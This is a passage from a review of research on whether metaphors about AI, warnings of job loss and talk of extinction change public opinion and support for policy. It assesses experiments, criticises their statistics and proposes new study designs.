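*Linguistic Metaphors Shape Attitudes towards Immigration* describes a cleaner design. Everyone read the same facts about immigrant labor in one town, except for a single word near the beginning that described the change as an "increase", a "boost", an "invasion" or a "flood". People's attitudes and their predictions about the economy differed with the word. But "boost" implies approval and "invasion" disapproval, so an overall difference among the four words doesn't establish that "flood" differs from "increase", the comparison that matters for AI.

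The two studies also differ on whether a metaphor's effect depends on people's politics. In the one-word experiment, the metaphor removed much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so it must have affected them differently. Jimenez and colleagues found no sign that their metaphor worked better on conservatives or on liberals, though they hadn't designed the study to test this.

### Hurricanes, landslides and minefields

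Georgieva and Amodei describe AI, which people make, as if it were a natural disaster. *Mother Nature's Fury* (Hauser and Fleming, 2021) tested nearly the reverse in three studies with 1,936 people, describing natural disasters as if they were attackers. In the first study, 363 people imagined living in Nags Head, a beach town in North Carolina, as a hurricane approached. The plain version of the news report said the storm had "swept through" the Virgin Islands and was "predicted to make landfall". The attacker version said it had "battered" the islands and was "poised to strike".

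Readers of the attacker version expected more destroyed homes, more deaths and more days without power. Across the three studies, people who read about an attacker were also more likely to say they would evacuate. In the hurricane study the wording had no effect on worry, but most people's worry was already near the top of the scale. It also had no effect on whom people said they would blame if the storm destroyed their home.

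Part of the effect may have nothing to do with metaphor. A reporter who says a storm "battered" an island implies that it did a lot of damage, so a sensible reader should expect more damage in the next town. Similarly, calling AI a "tsunami" suggests both that nobody is in charge and that the change will be very large. An experiment could separate the effects of these two suggestions only by including a plain version that says the change will be very large.

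Zhang and Yang (2023), in *The landslide’s conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect*, tested a use of the image closer to Georgieva's. In their study, 416 people in China read about an economic crisis, described either literally or as a landslide, and then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Landslide version | Literal version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you save more? | 3.93 | 3.81 | .15 |
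| Will you worry about your finances? | 3.92 | 3.80 | .22 |
| Will factories close? | 3.58 | 3.50 | .40 |

Zhang and Yang concluded that the metaphor "indeed affected" how people saw the crisis, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The study doesn't rule out an effect, because the 95 percent confidence interval for worry runs from about −0.06 to 0.30. However, readers of the literal version were older, at 31.8 years on average compared with 28.5 for readers of the landslide version. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap in a study this large, and any difference in the answers could come from age.

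"Landslide" may also have been too familiar to have much effect. In a large database of Chinese texts, Zhang and Yang found the word used 1,372 times to describe economic decline, more than a third of all its uses. "Tsunami" described financial crises only 60 times. Readers might not notice the metaphor in an economic "landslide", just as English readers don't notice the one in a "falling" price. Nobody knows whether "AI tsunami" still makes readers picture a wave.

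In *Navigating the climate change minefield*, Johnstone and Stickles tested a common worry among critics that frightening metaphors make people give up. They recruited 1,542 Americans who accepted that climate change is real, and analyzed the answers of the 1,201 who passed an attention check. Each person read a short article that called climate change a "cliff edge", a "minefield" or simply an "issue". Half the metaphorical versions included people in the scene, with lines such as "we are driving the earth towards it". Readers then rated how urgent it was to act, how likely the United States was to avoid the worst, and how much their own actions could help.

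The metaphors could hardly raise readers' sense of urgency, because 96 percent already rated it high. They made no difference to whether people thought their own actions could help, but they did not make people more hopeless about the outcome. An estimated 66 percent of readers of the plain version thought the country was unlikely to avoid the worst, compared with 59 percent for the cliff version and about 58 percent for the minefield version. Only the difference between the minefield and plain versions was statistically significant.

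Johnstone and Stickles's results don't establish their conclusion that a metaphor gives people hope only when the text also shows people acting. They based it on the fact that only the versions with people differed significantly from the plain one. But the versions without people narrowly missed significance, and the estimated shares of pessimists were similar, at 56 percent with people and 60 percent without. The study also had no version that showed people acting but used no metaphor, so showing people acting might have produced the whole effect. One of the paper's tables lists different shares of pessimists for the two versions without people, 27 percent and 48 percent. Those would be the most hopeful readers in the study, so at least one figure is probably a misprint.

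The experiment is evidence against the idea that all frightening images cause despair. But people can stop before a cliff or turn back from a minefield. Since nobody can stop or steer a tsunami, a study of fatalism about AI would have to test the tsunami image itself.

Johnstone and Stickles also describe an earlier experiment in which people felt more urgency about climate change, and were more willing to change their habits, when it was called a war than when it was called a race. Journalists use both metaphors for AI development, and Nguyen's study of The Guardian counted them together, though they may affect readers differently.

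### The beast and the virus

Much of this research follows the method of Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who found that people proposed more policing and punishment when a report called crime a "beast" than when it called crime a "virus". Their finding is well known, but it is less secure than its reputation suggests.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a version that called crime a "problem", because comparing the beast and virus metaphors can't show whether either one differs in effect from plain language. They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the metaphor in readers' minds. In two of the experiments, people gave their views on crime policy before and after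 reading.

Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphors. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one, and they again found no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied by changing which policies they counted as fitting each metaphor. When they reanalyzed Steen and colleagues' data with the new classification, they found the effect, according to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. The classification is debatable. In their earlier work, for example, they counted "neighborhood watch programs" and "community outreach" together as enforcement, although outreach sounds more like reform. But if the effect appears under one reasonable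 classification and disappears under another, it is probably small.

The German study, by Ursula Christmann and Anne-Louise Göhring, has the same weakness. They asked 115 students and graduates what a city should do about crime. When they left out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, people who had read a description of crime as a beast proposed more enforcement (p = .034). They used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .068, just short of significance. When they included the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was not significant even with the one-tailed test. They still called the replication successful.

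In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that their metaphor effect had persisted despite a shift in public opinion about crime. They also argued that a metaphor works best near the start of a text, because readers then use it to interpret what follows. If so, "tsunami" would matter more in a headline than in an executive's remark late in the article.

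Most of these studies are too small to settle much alone, but their combined results are clearer. Across 55 experiments on political subjects from 2000 to 2017 that varied only the metaphorical words, opinion shifted by an average of just 0.04 standard deviations. The average was 0.27 for beliefs, such as how serious a threat is, and 0.03 for attitudes, such as support for a policy. In Hauser and Fleming's hurricane study, the wording likewise changed forecasts of damage but not feelings. A tsunami headline might therefore change how many jobs people expect AI to affect but hardly change which laws they want.

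Another 36 experiments built a whole story around a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a contest, and their average effect was larger, at 0.22 standard deviations. Those stories also differed in the information they gave readers, so the metaphor can't account for the whole effect. But the larger effect suggests that Suleyman's book, which organizes a whole theory around waves, is more likely to change minds than a passing phrase in a speech.

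Experience may weaken a metaphor's effect. Liu and Chen's *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023) reports two experiments, with 547 and 604 people, that compared warnings describing phone fraud as a war with warnings in plain language. The war wording made fraud seem more serious only to people who had never experienced it, and only in short messages. If the same is true of AI, a tsunami headline would most affect people who rarely use it and read only the headline.

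### Wording about AI

Another common kind of metaphor describes AI as if it were a person. Critics say this language makes AI seem more capable than it is and hides the responsibility of the companies behind it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested these claims on 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as YouTube). The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. In the language model set, one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions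 about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the answers about the two technologies, the Bayes factors favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. The result for the other measure, about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

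The articles on recommendation systems come close to testing O'Connor's objection. The humanlike version said the systems themselves were "strongly influencing" what people buy and watch, while the other version said that "companies use them" to do this, which names who is in charge. Readers of the second version did not hold developers more responsible for harm. This counts against Ball's worry that describing a model as having "gone rogue" shifts blame away from its maker, although a news story about one dramatic accident might have more effect than scattered phrases in an explanatory article.

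A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The result on safety testing is less firm because the questions about it were different after the reading, which could explain some of the fall. Although the articles were about catastrophe, the evidence on whether they changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive. This group's answers show that a single session can change opinions about AI, so the study could have detected a large effect of wording if there had been one.

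Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. They used more humanlike language after the catastrophe articles than before. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is 2.7, and the paper's next paragraph calls a factor of 2.9 weak.

Pictures of AI may also have little effect on opinion by themselves. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed a nationally representative sample of Americans pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films, or no picture at all. The pictures did not change support for AI by themselves, but they did alter the effects of the text that came with them. Readers supported AI more after a text about social progress than after one about Pandora's box, but the texts differed in argument as well as wording. The results suggest that a Terminator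 photograph above a sober article affects opinion less than critics of such pictures fear.

Definitions of AI can change how people picture it. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, asked people what AI is before and after showing them one of several definitions. At first, some described AI as computation, some as a human creation, some as an imitation of human intelligence and some as a sentient, independent being. Afterwards, 21 percent said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI finds patterns in data, and made them less likely to describe it as conscious. But a definition teaches people something, so this is evidence that information about AI can change beliefs. It doesn't show that a metaphor can do so when the facts stay the same.

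Researchers can also ask people for their own metaphors. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, on the theory that a metaphor can reveal attitudes people find hard to put into words. Answers like these can show which metaphors go with trust or distrust, but not whether the metaphor or the attitude came first. Someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because she thinks of it that way, or may have picked the word because she already distrusted it.

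The paper also illustrates how later accounts can exaggerate the evidence that metaphors change opinion. It reports that the "virus" version of the crime study led readers to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. According to Steen and colleagues, people in that study preferred enforcement overall, and the word "virus" only weakened that preference.

### From immigrants and hurricanes to AI

These subjects differ from AI in ways that could make the wave metaphor stronger or weaker. When Jimenez and colleagues ran their experiments, a dispute over the border wall had just shut down much of the American government. Readers already had a barrier in mind, so the metaphor only had to make it more attractive. No AI policy is as familiar as the border wall or as similar to a sea wall. But many people have firmer views on immigration than on AI, and wording may have more effect where views are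 less settled.

Climate readers were already almost as concerned as they could be, but readers of AI news may have plenty of room to become more concerned, given how low existential risk ranked in the Seismic Foundation's research. Hauser and Fleming's readers knew about the hurricane only from the report. People who read about AI in 2026 have usually seen hundreds of other headlines and have often used a chatbot, so they should learn less from one more word.

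A reasonable guess is that a single mention of a wave or tsunami changes opinion about AI by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and affects people's forecasts more than their policy preferences. The evidence is too weak to predict whether any change in policy preferences would favor retraining workers or restricting AI.

Researchers could find out by expanding the three-version experiment that would test O'Connor's claim. They would need to separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the size of the change, and the effect of a tsunami from that of a flood that people might hold back. The articles would be identical except for the opening, which the headline would repeat.

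| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Tsunami | "A tsunami of AI is about to hit office work." |
| Flood | "A flood of AI is about to pour into office work." |
| Plain but large | "AI is about to change office work enormously and very fast." |
| Companies | "Companies are about to use AI to change office work enormously and very fast." |

The researchers should ask participants about their politics before showing them the article, so that they can safely adjust for it. Afterward, they should ask how soon participants expect the change, whether anyone could stop it, who is responsible for it, and how much they support preparing for it and restricting it. They should preregister which policies count as preparation and which as restriction, to avoid another dispute like the one over the beast and virus metaphors.

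The study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions. Detecting a difference of 0.04, which is typical of earlier experiments on metaphorical words, would take about 9,800 in each group. If people who read the tsunami version supported restrictions less than those who read the plain but large version, the result would support O'Connor's view. If they supported restrictions more, Amodei would have a good reason to keep using the word. If the smaller study found that every difference was within about 0.1 of zero, writers could choose their metaphors for accuracy without worrying about how one headline affects its readers.

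Even that would test only the effect of reading one article once. A newspaper could test repeated exposure by randomly dividing willing subscribers to its daily email into two equal groups. For several months, it would send one group headlines with water metaphors and the other plain headlines, then survey both groups about AI.

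## Whether warnings of sudden job loss raise concern and support for policy

Amodei blamed governments' inaction on the public's failure to grasp the risks, which assumes that people who see a great change coming soon will demand that someone prepare for it. Researchers have tested this assumption on jobs and found little support for it. Warnings of job loss can make people more worried about workers in general, but predicting that the losses will come sooner adds little to that worry, and the worry often doesn't turn into support for any particular policy.

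### Two years away or thirty-six

The political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in The Journal of Politics. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and that it could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. A control group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and said how much they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

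Shorter timelines generally did not make readers more worried or more supportive of any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of government action.

UC Merced's own news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives conflicting accounts of how the forecasts affected worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The paper's abstract contradicts the first account and is consistent with the second. The first account may be a garbled version of the combined result, in which reading any forecast raised concern a little.

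The most distant date, 2060, worried people most, which seems surprising because the worry was about losing a job within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 sounded more credible than 2026. Another possibility is that the 2060 group narrowly reached significance while the other two narrowly missed it. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, with a lower chance for smaller differences. The result is decent evidence that a near date doesn't frighten people much more than a far one, but poor evidence that it frightens them less.

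In the experiment, telling readers that automation was near barely changed their own estimates of when it would come, and Menon and Zhang called these beliefs "stubborn". Amodei could therefore reply that the readers still hadn't seen the tsunami. To learn what people want once they believe automation is near, researchers would need a message that changes their minds about the date.

It's hard to guess whether readers would take a forecast of transformative AI more seriously now than in March 2024. At that time, a reader told to expect it by 2026 could compare that with the chatbots then available. Someone told now to expect it by 2028 might be easier to convince, because she would have much more capable systems in mind, but she would also know that 2026 had arrived without mass unemployment.

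### Bad news, good news and trust in democracy

Warnings about jobs could also affect whether people take part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to see AI as replacing jobs rather than creating them, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for their politics, background and attitudes to technology.

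To test whether this view of AI was the cause, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labor, and others read about one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier draft relied on a single experiment with 400 Americans, so the published finding has stronger support.

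The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. With about 600 people in each group, a difference between groups must be at least about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the measured effects were probably at least that large, though they could still be small by ordinary standards.

The experiments also compared bad news with good news, so the gap in trust could have arisen because the story about new jobs raised trust while the story about lost jobs had no effect. The experiments therefore show that the two descriptions of AI have different effects, but not that a warning lowers trust.

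In their universities' joint press release, AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers suggest a remedy close to O'Connor's view of the wave metaphor. Granulo says people's beliefs could change if they heard that the path of AI "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". This is plausible, but neither story was designed to test it. A story about new jobs can also present AI's path as inevitable. To test the remedy, the researchers would need a third story in which AI threatens jobs but voters can influence the outcome.

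### What people will sign

A much larger experiment came close to that third version, because its warning ended with a politician promising to help. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read no statement, and the rest each read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

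Among people who read none of the statements, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The statements changed these answers as follows, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
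| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

A warning about jobs can raise demand for government action, in this case from 64 to about 71 percent. It is less clear what people want the government to do. Support for redistribution rose by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so raising the subject probably matters more than frightening people. Support for regulation and education also seemed to rise, though this is less certain. Battiston and colleagues write in their discussion that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimates. The clearest difference between the statements was over a tax on robots, which people supported more after reading the pessimistic statement than after reading the optimistic one.

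The petitions were real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Overall, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Part of the drop may be due to the survey's design, since the polling company would not allow a link to the petitions until the end.

Of those who did sign, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether a warning about jobs made people more or less likely to sign. The last column of the table therefore shows only willingness to sign.

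The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad for these results. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning about a wave, had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues have better evidence that such effects fade. When they surveyed 2,991 of the same people again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. A lot had happened in between, including an American presidential election, which may have outweighed the effect of a single statement.

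### Other people's jobs

Before ChatGPT, researchers had found that people worry about automation more for others than for themselves. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports an early 2019 survey of 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. The Phoenix Center cites a similar gap in Pew Research Center data on AI, in which about three in four employed Americans expected a major impact on workers and about a third expected one on their own work.

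The Phoenix Center points out that nobody knows these people's true risk, so their optimism may not be wishful thinking. The two answers can also both be correct. If AI eliminated one job in five, the effect on workers would be major, but four workers in five would keep their jobs.

Colombe Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022) found that a news story can widen the gap between people's concern about American jobs and their concern about their own. In the study, 2,977 Americans read about a food company laying off a fifth of its workers. One version gave no cause, and another said that machines would do part of the work. Readers of the version with machines were more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs, but not about its effect on their own. Their support for helping workers, taxing and regulating firms, and restricting trade and immigration stayed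 within 0.04 standard deviations of the other group's. Because both groups read about layoffs, the comparison shows only that blaming machines made almost no difference to policy support. News of layoffs may still have an effect.

People did respond when the threat was to their own jobs. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, a Cambridge working paper, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Half of them then saw a figure for their own occupation next to their guess. Those whose guess was below the figure wanted higher taxes, a larger basic income and more public retraining, and were more inclined to join a union. When the figure exceeded the guess by 50 percentage points or more, the income tax rate they preferred rose by 4 points and the basic income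 they wanted roughly doubled.

The figures were averages of what workers in each occupation had guessed in a 2020 survey rather than forecasts in any strong sense, which makes the size of the response more striking. Some participants, though, heard that the figures came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, where economists had analyzed the survey. The bad news made people want more from the government, but it did not make them more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation, and it lowered their intention to vote in the next presidential election.

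However, feeling threatened doesn't always increase support for policy. *Automation and the future of work* (Jeffrey, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,500 people in the United Kingdom. As participants came to feel more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. It rose when the text they read also led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair. Ladreit's results are consistent with this, since readers who learned that machines were the cause became 4.2 percentage points more likely to say that firms are justified in automating. If worried people demand action when they see unfairness, the image of a wave is poorly suited to building support, because people don't think of waves as unfair.

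### Four explanations

Menon and Zhang's explanation is that people disbelieve near dates, which would explain why the 2026 forecast caused no more worry than the 2060 one. But readers who saw the 2060 date did become more worried and still didn't want more policy, so disbelief can't fully explain the results. Menon and Zhang also didn't test how much a forecast's credibility matters. Each missed deadline would presumably increase disbelief, including the two-year deadline that Reuters reported from Georgieva's 2024 speech.

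Perhaps people believe the warning but feel personally safe. Ladreit favors this explanation, and the response to Golin and Rauh's personal figures supports it. But in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention without changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. That result counts against the explanation, since people will sometimes ask the government to protect others. The feeling of safety may also fade. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen surveyed people in mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted generative AI, and think personal worry may grow as companies use it more (*Does AI change what people expect from government*). In a more recent poll of working-class American voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 73 percent worried about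 job losses in the country and 62 percent about an effect on themselves or people close to them. That gap is much smaller than Pew's, but including "people close to them" in the question must have narrowed it.

Fatalism would explain why frightened people withdraw from politics. Someone who thinks nothing can stop AI from taking jobs has little reason to vote or argue about it, which fits the findings of Granulo and colleagues, and those of Golin and Rauh. But people may also lose trust in democracy because they blame politicians for letting AI take jobs, which is closer to anger than resignation. Raff says in the press release that the reasons need further research. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement didn't discourage people from signing a petition, perhaps because the politician's promise gave them some hope.

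The fourth possibility is that most people already agree with the warnings, which therefore can't persuade them. In a May 2026 Verasight poll, 68 percent of Americans expected AI to cause widespread job losses within ten years (*68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*, 2026). The polling group Data for Progress found that 74 percent of voters supported taxing AI companies to pay for retraining displaced workers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found broad support for regulating AI, with no differences between occupations.

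High support can't be the full explanation, though, because 64 percent left room for a rise to 71. A universal basic income was the least popular proposal Data for Progress listed, at 59 percent, so a good warning should have been able to increase support for it. But support for a basic income didn't change in Menon and Zhang's study either.

An unchanged average can also hide changes that cancel out. Arntz and colleagues gave some participants evidence that robots had not reduced total employment, which lowered their concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Technological optimists then wanted less government action, neutral people wanted slightly more, and pessimists' views didn't change. People may also swap one policy for another. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that the 37.5 percent of respondents who expected AI to replace workers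 and do other economic harm favored taxing and regulating it, while the 33.5 percent who expected it to complement workers' skills favored helping workers adapt. A warning that moved someone from the second group to the first could lead her to support restricting AI instead of retraining workers, without changing how much government action she wanted in total.

### Making the risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to give people a sense of personal risk instead of a date. Participants spent several minutes writing a story about their own future, helped by an AI system that used details of their lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Other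 participants read a ready-made story on the same theme or wrote about something unrelated.

Writing made the risk feel closer than reading a ready-made story did, by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). The effects on policy support differed much more. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and was not reliably higher than among people who had written about something unrelated. The experiments used different policy questions, so the two topics may differ less than these figures suggest.

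Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects among people who had known little about the issue, especially on how close it felt to them. The same approach may therefore work less well for AI and jobs, since most people have already heard a great deal about the subject. The finding also supports Menon and Zhang's broader point that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for reducing it.

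### Telling the explanations apart

To learn how believing the forecast, feeling safe or feeling helpless affects readers' responses, researchers would have to change each of these themselves, by giving everyone the same warning and adding something to it for randomly chosen readers. Asking readers about them afterwards would not be enough, because people who believe a forecast differ in other ways from people who don't.

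| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in near dates | Add the forecasters' record of correct predictions | A near date raises policy support only when readers see the record |
| Feeling personally safe | Give the risk for the reader's own occupation instead of for workers in general | Only the personal figure raises policy support |
| Fatalism | Add a case in which workers changed how their employer used technology | The case makes people more willing to act, though no less worried |
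| Support already high | Ask people to divide a fixed budget as well as to approve or reject each policy | The warning changes the budget but not the approval |

The Swedish miners who got anonymous location tags would be a good case for the third row. The budget in the fourth row would show changes in salience that approval does not, because someone who has always supported retraining may come to think it more urgent than roads or defense.

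If researchers varied the additions independently, every participant would count toward each comparison. About 3,140 people would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from any one addition. The comparison in the first row would require about four times as many people, because it tests whether the difference between a near and a far date is larger when readers see the forecasters' record.

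Some of this work has begun. In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Matthias Haslberger of St.Gallen describes an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants see one video of expert predictions about the economy and another that simulates working alongside an AI or competing with one. Comparing the two should help show whether a personal encounter affects policy views more than a forecast does.

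In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned a smaller experiment at Cornell University with 1,500 people. One video explains how technology can replace workers, and another explains how it can make them more productive. A third, about an unrelated idea in economics, provides the neutral comparison missing from Granulo and colleagues' results. But with about 500 viewers per video, the experiment would often miss effects smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations.

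Bottan and Preuss also planned to record whether people opt in to improving their skills, which is closer to action than a rating on a scale. Other researchers could offer a petition link straight after the warning and record which participants sign. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 13 in 14 of the people who were willing to sign a petition never signed anything, so a study that asked only about willingness could wrongly count such people as mobilized.

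## Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns or moves people to act

Human extinction is outside everyone's experience, unlike job loss, which most people have seen happen to someone they know. Nature's editors and others said that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from the harms it already causes. Some campaigners who fear extinction themselves now say the warnings are true but don't get the public to act.

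### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 different people. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

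Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines were about AI's existential threats, the second's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across groups.

Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realized afterwards that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed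 the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| What readers rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

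Readers' ratings of AI's potential to cause a catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point on average. Study 3 also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 was not significant after correction. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are positive, though only one of those five is significant. If the headlines had also distracted readers from immediate harms, these figures should be negative.

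The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its corrected P value of 0.051 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but so small a difference is a poor reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the fall didn't recur in Study 3, where the P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40. The effect could still be real in some conditions, since Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. People who have just read about human extinction might well consider a biased hiring program less serious without thinking it any less likely.

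A rating scale is also a weak test of distraction, because the argument is about scarce time and attention, and someone filling in a survey can give every problem a 9. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but the article presents only the ratings.

They conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms, which also goes a little beyond the data. Participants thought existential risks less likely and AI less capable of causing them, but people often worry most about things they think unlikely. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. This is odd, since extinction would be far worse than job losses, and they may not have taken the impact scale very literally.

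Polls from 2026 provide a rough test outside the laboratory. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Warnings of extinction filled the news in September, and at the end of that month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent, almost unchanged. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, likewise reports no conflict between concerns in a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

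*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) likewise found that people who fear AI could become uncontrollable tend to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. That may only mean that some people are more prone to worry in general.

None of this evidence covers newsrooms, funders or legislators, where the distraction argument is most plausible. Hoes and Gilardi measured what readers thought just after seeing five headlines, not whether an editor who runs a story about superintelligence drops one about facial recognition, or whether a foundation that pays for research on rogue AI cuts its grants for work on bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. To test the claim about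 institutions, researchers could count committee hearings, reporters' assignments and grants on each kind of risk before and after the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. They would also have to check whether the total grew.

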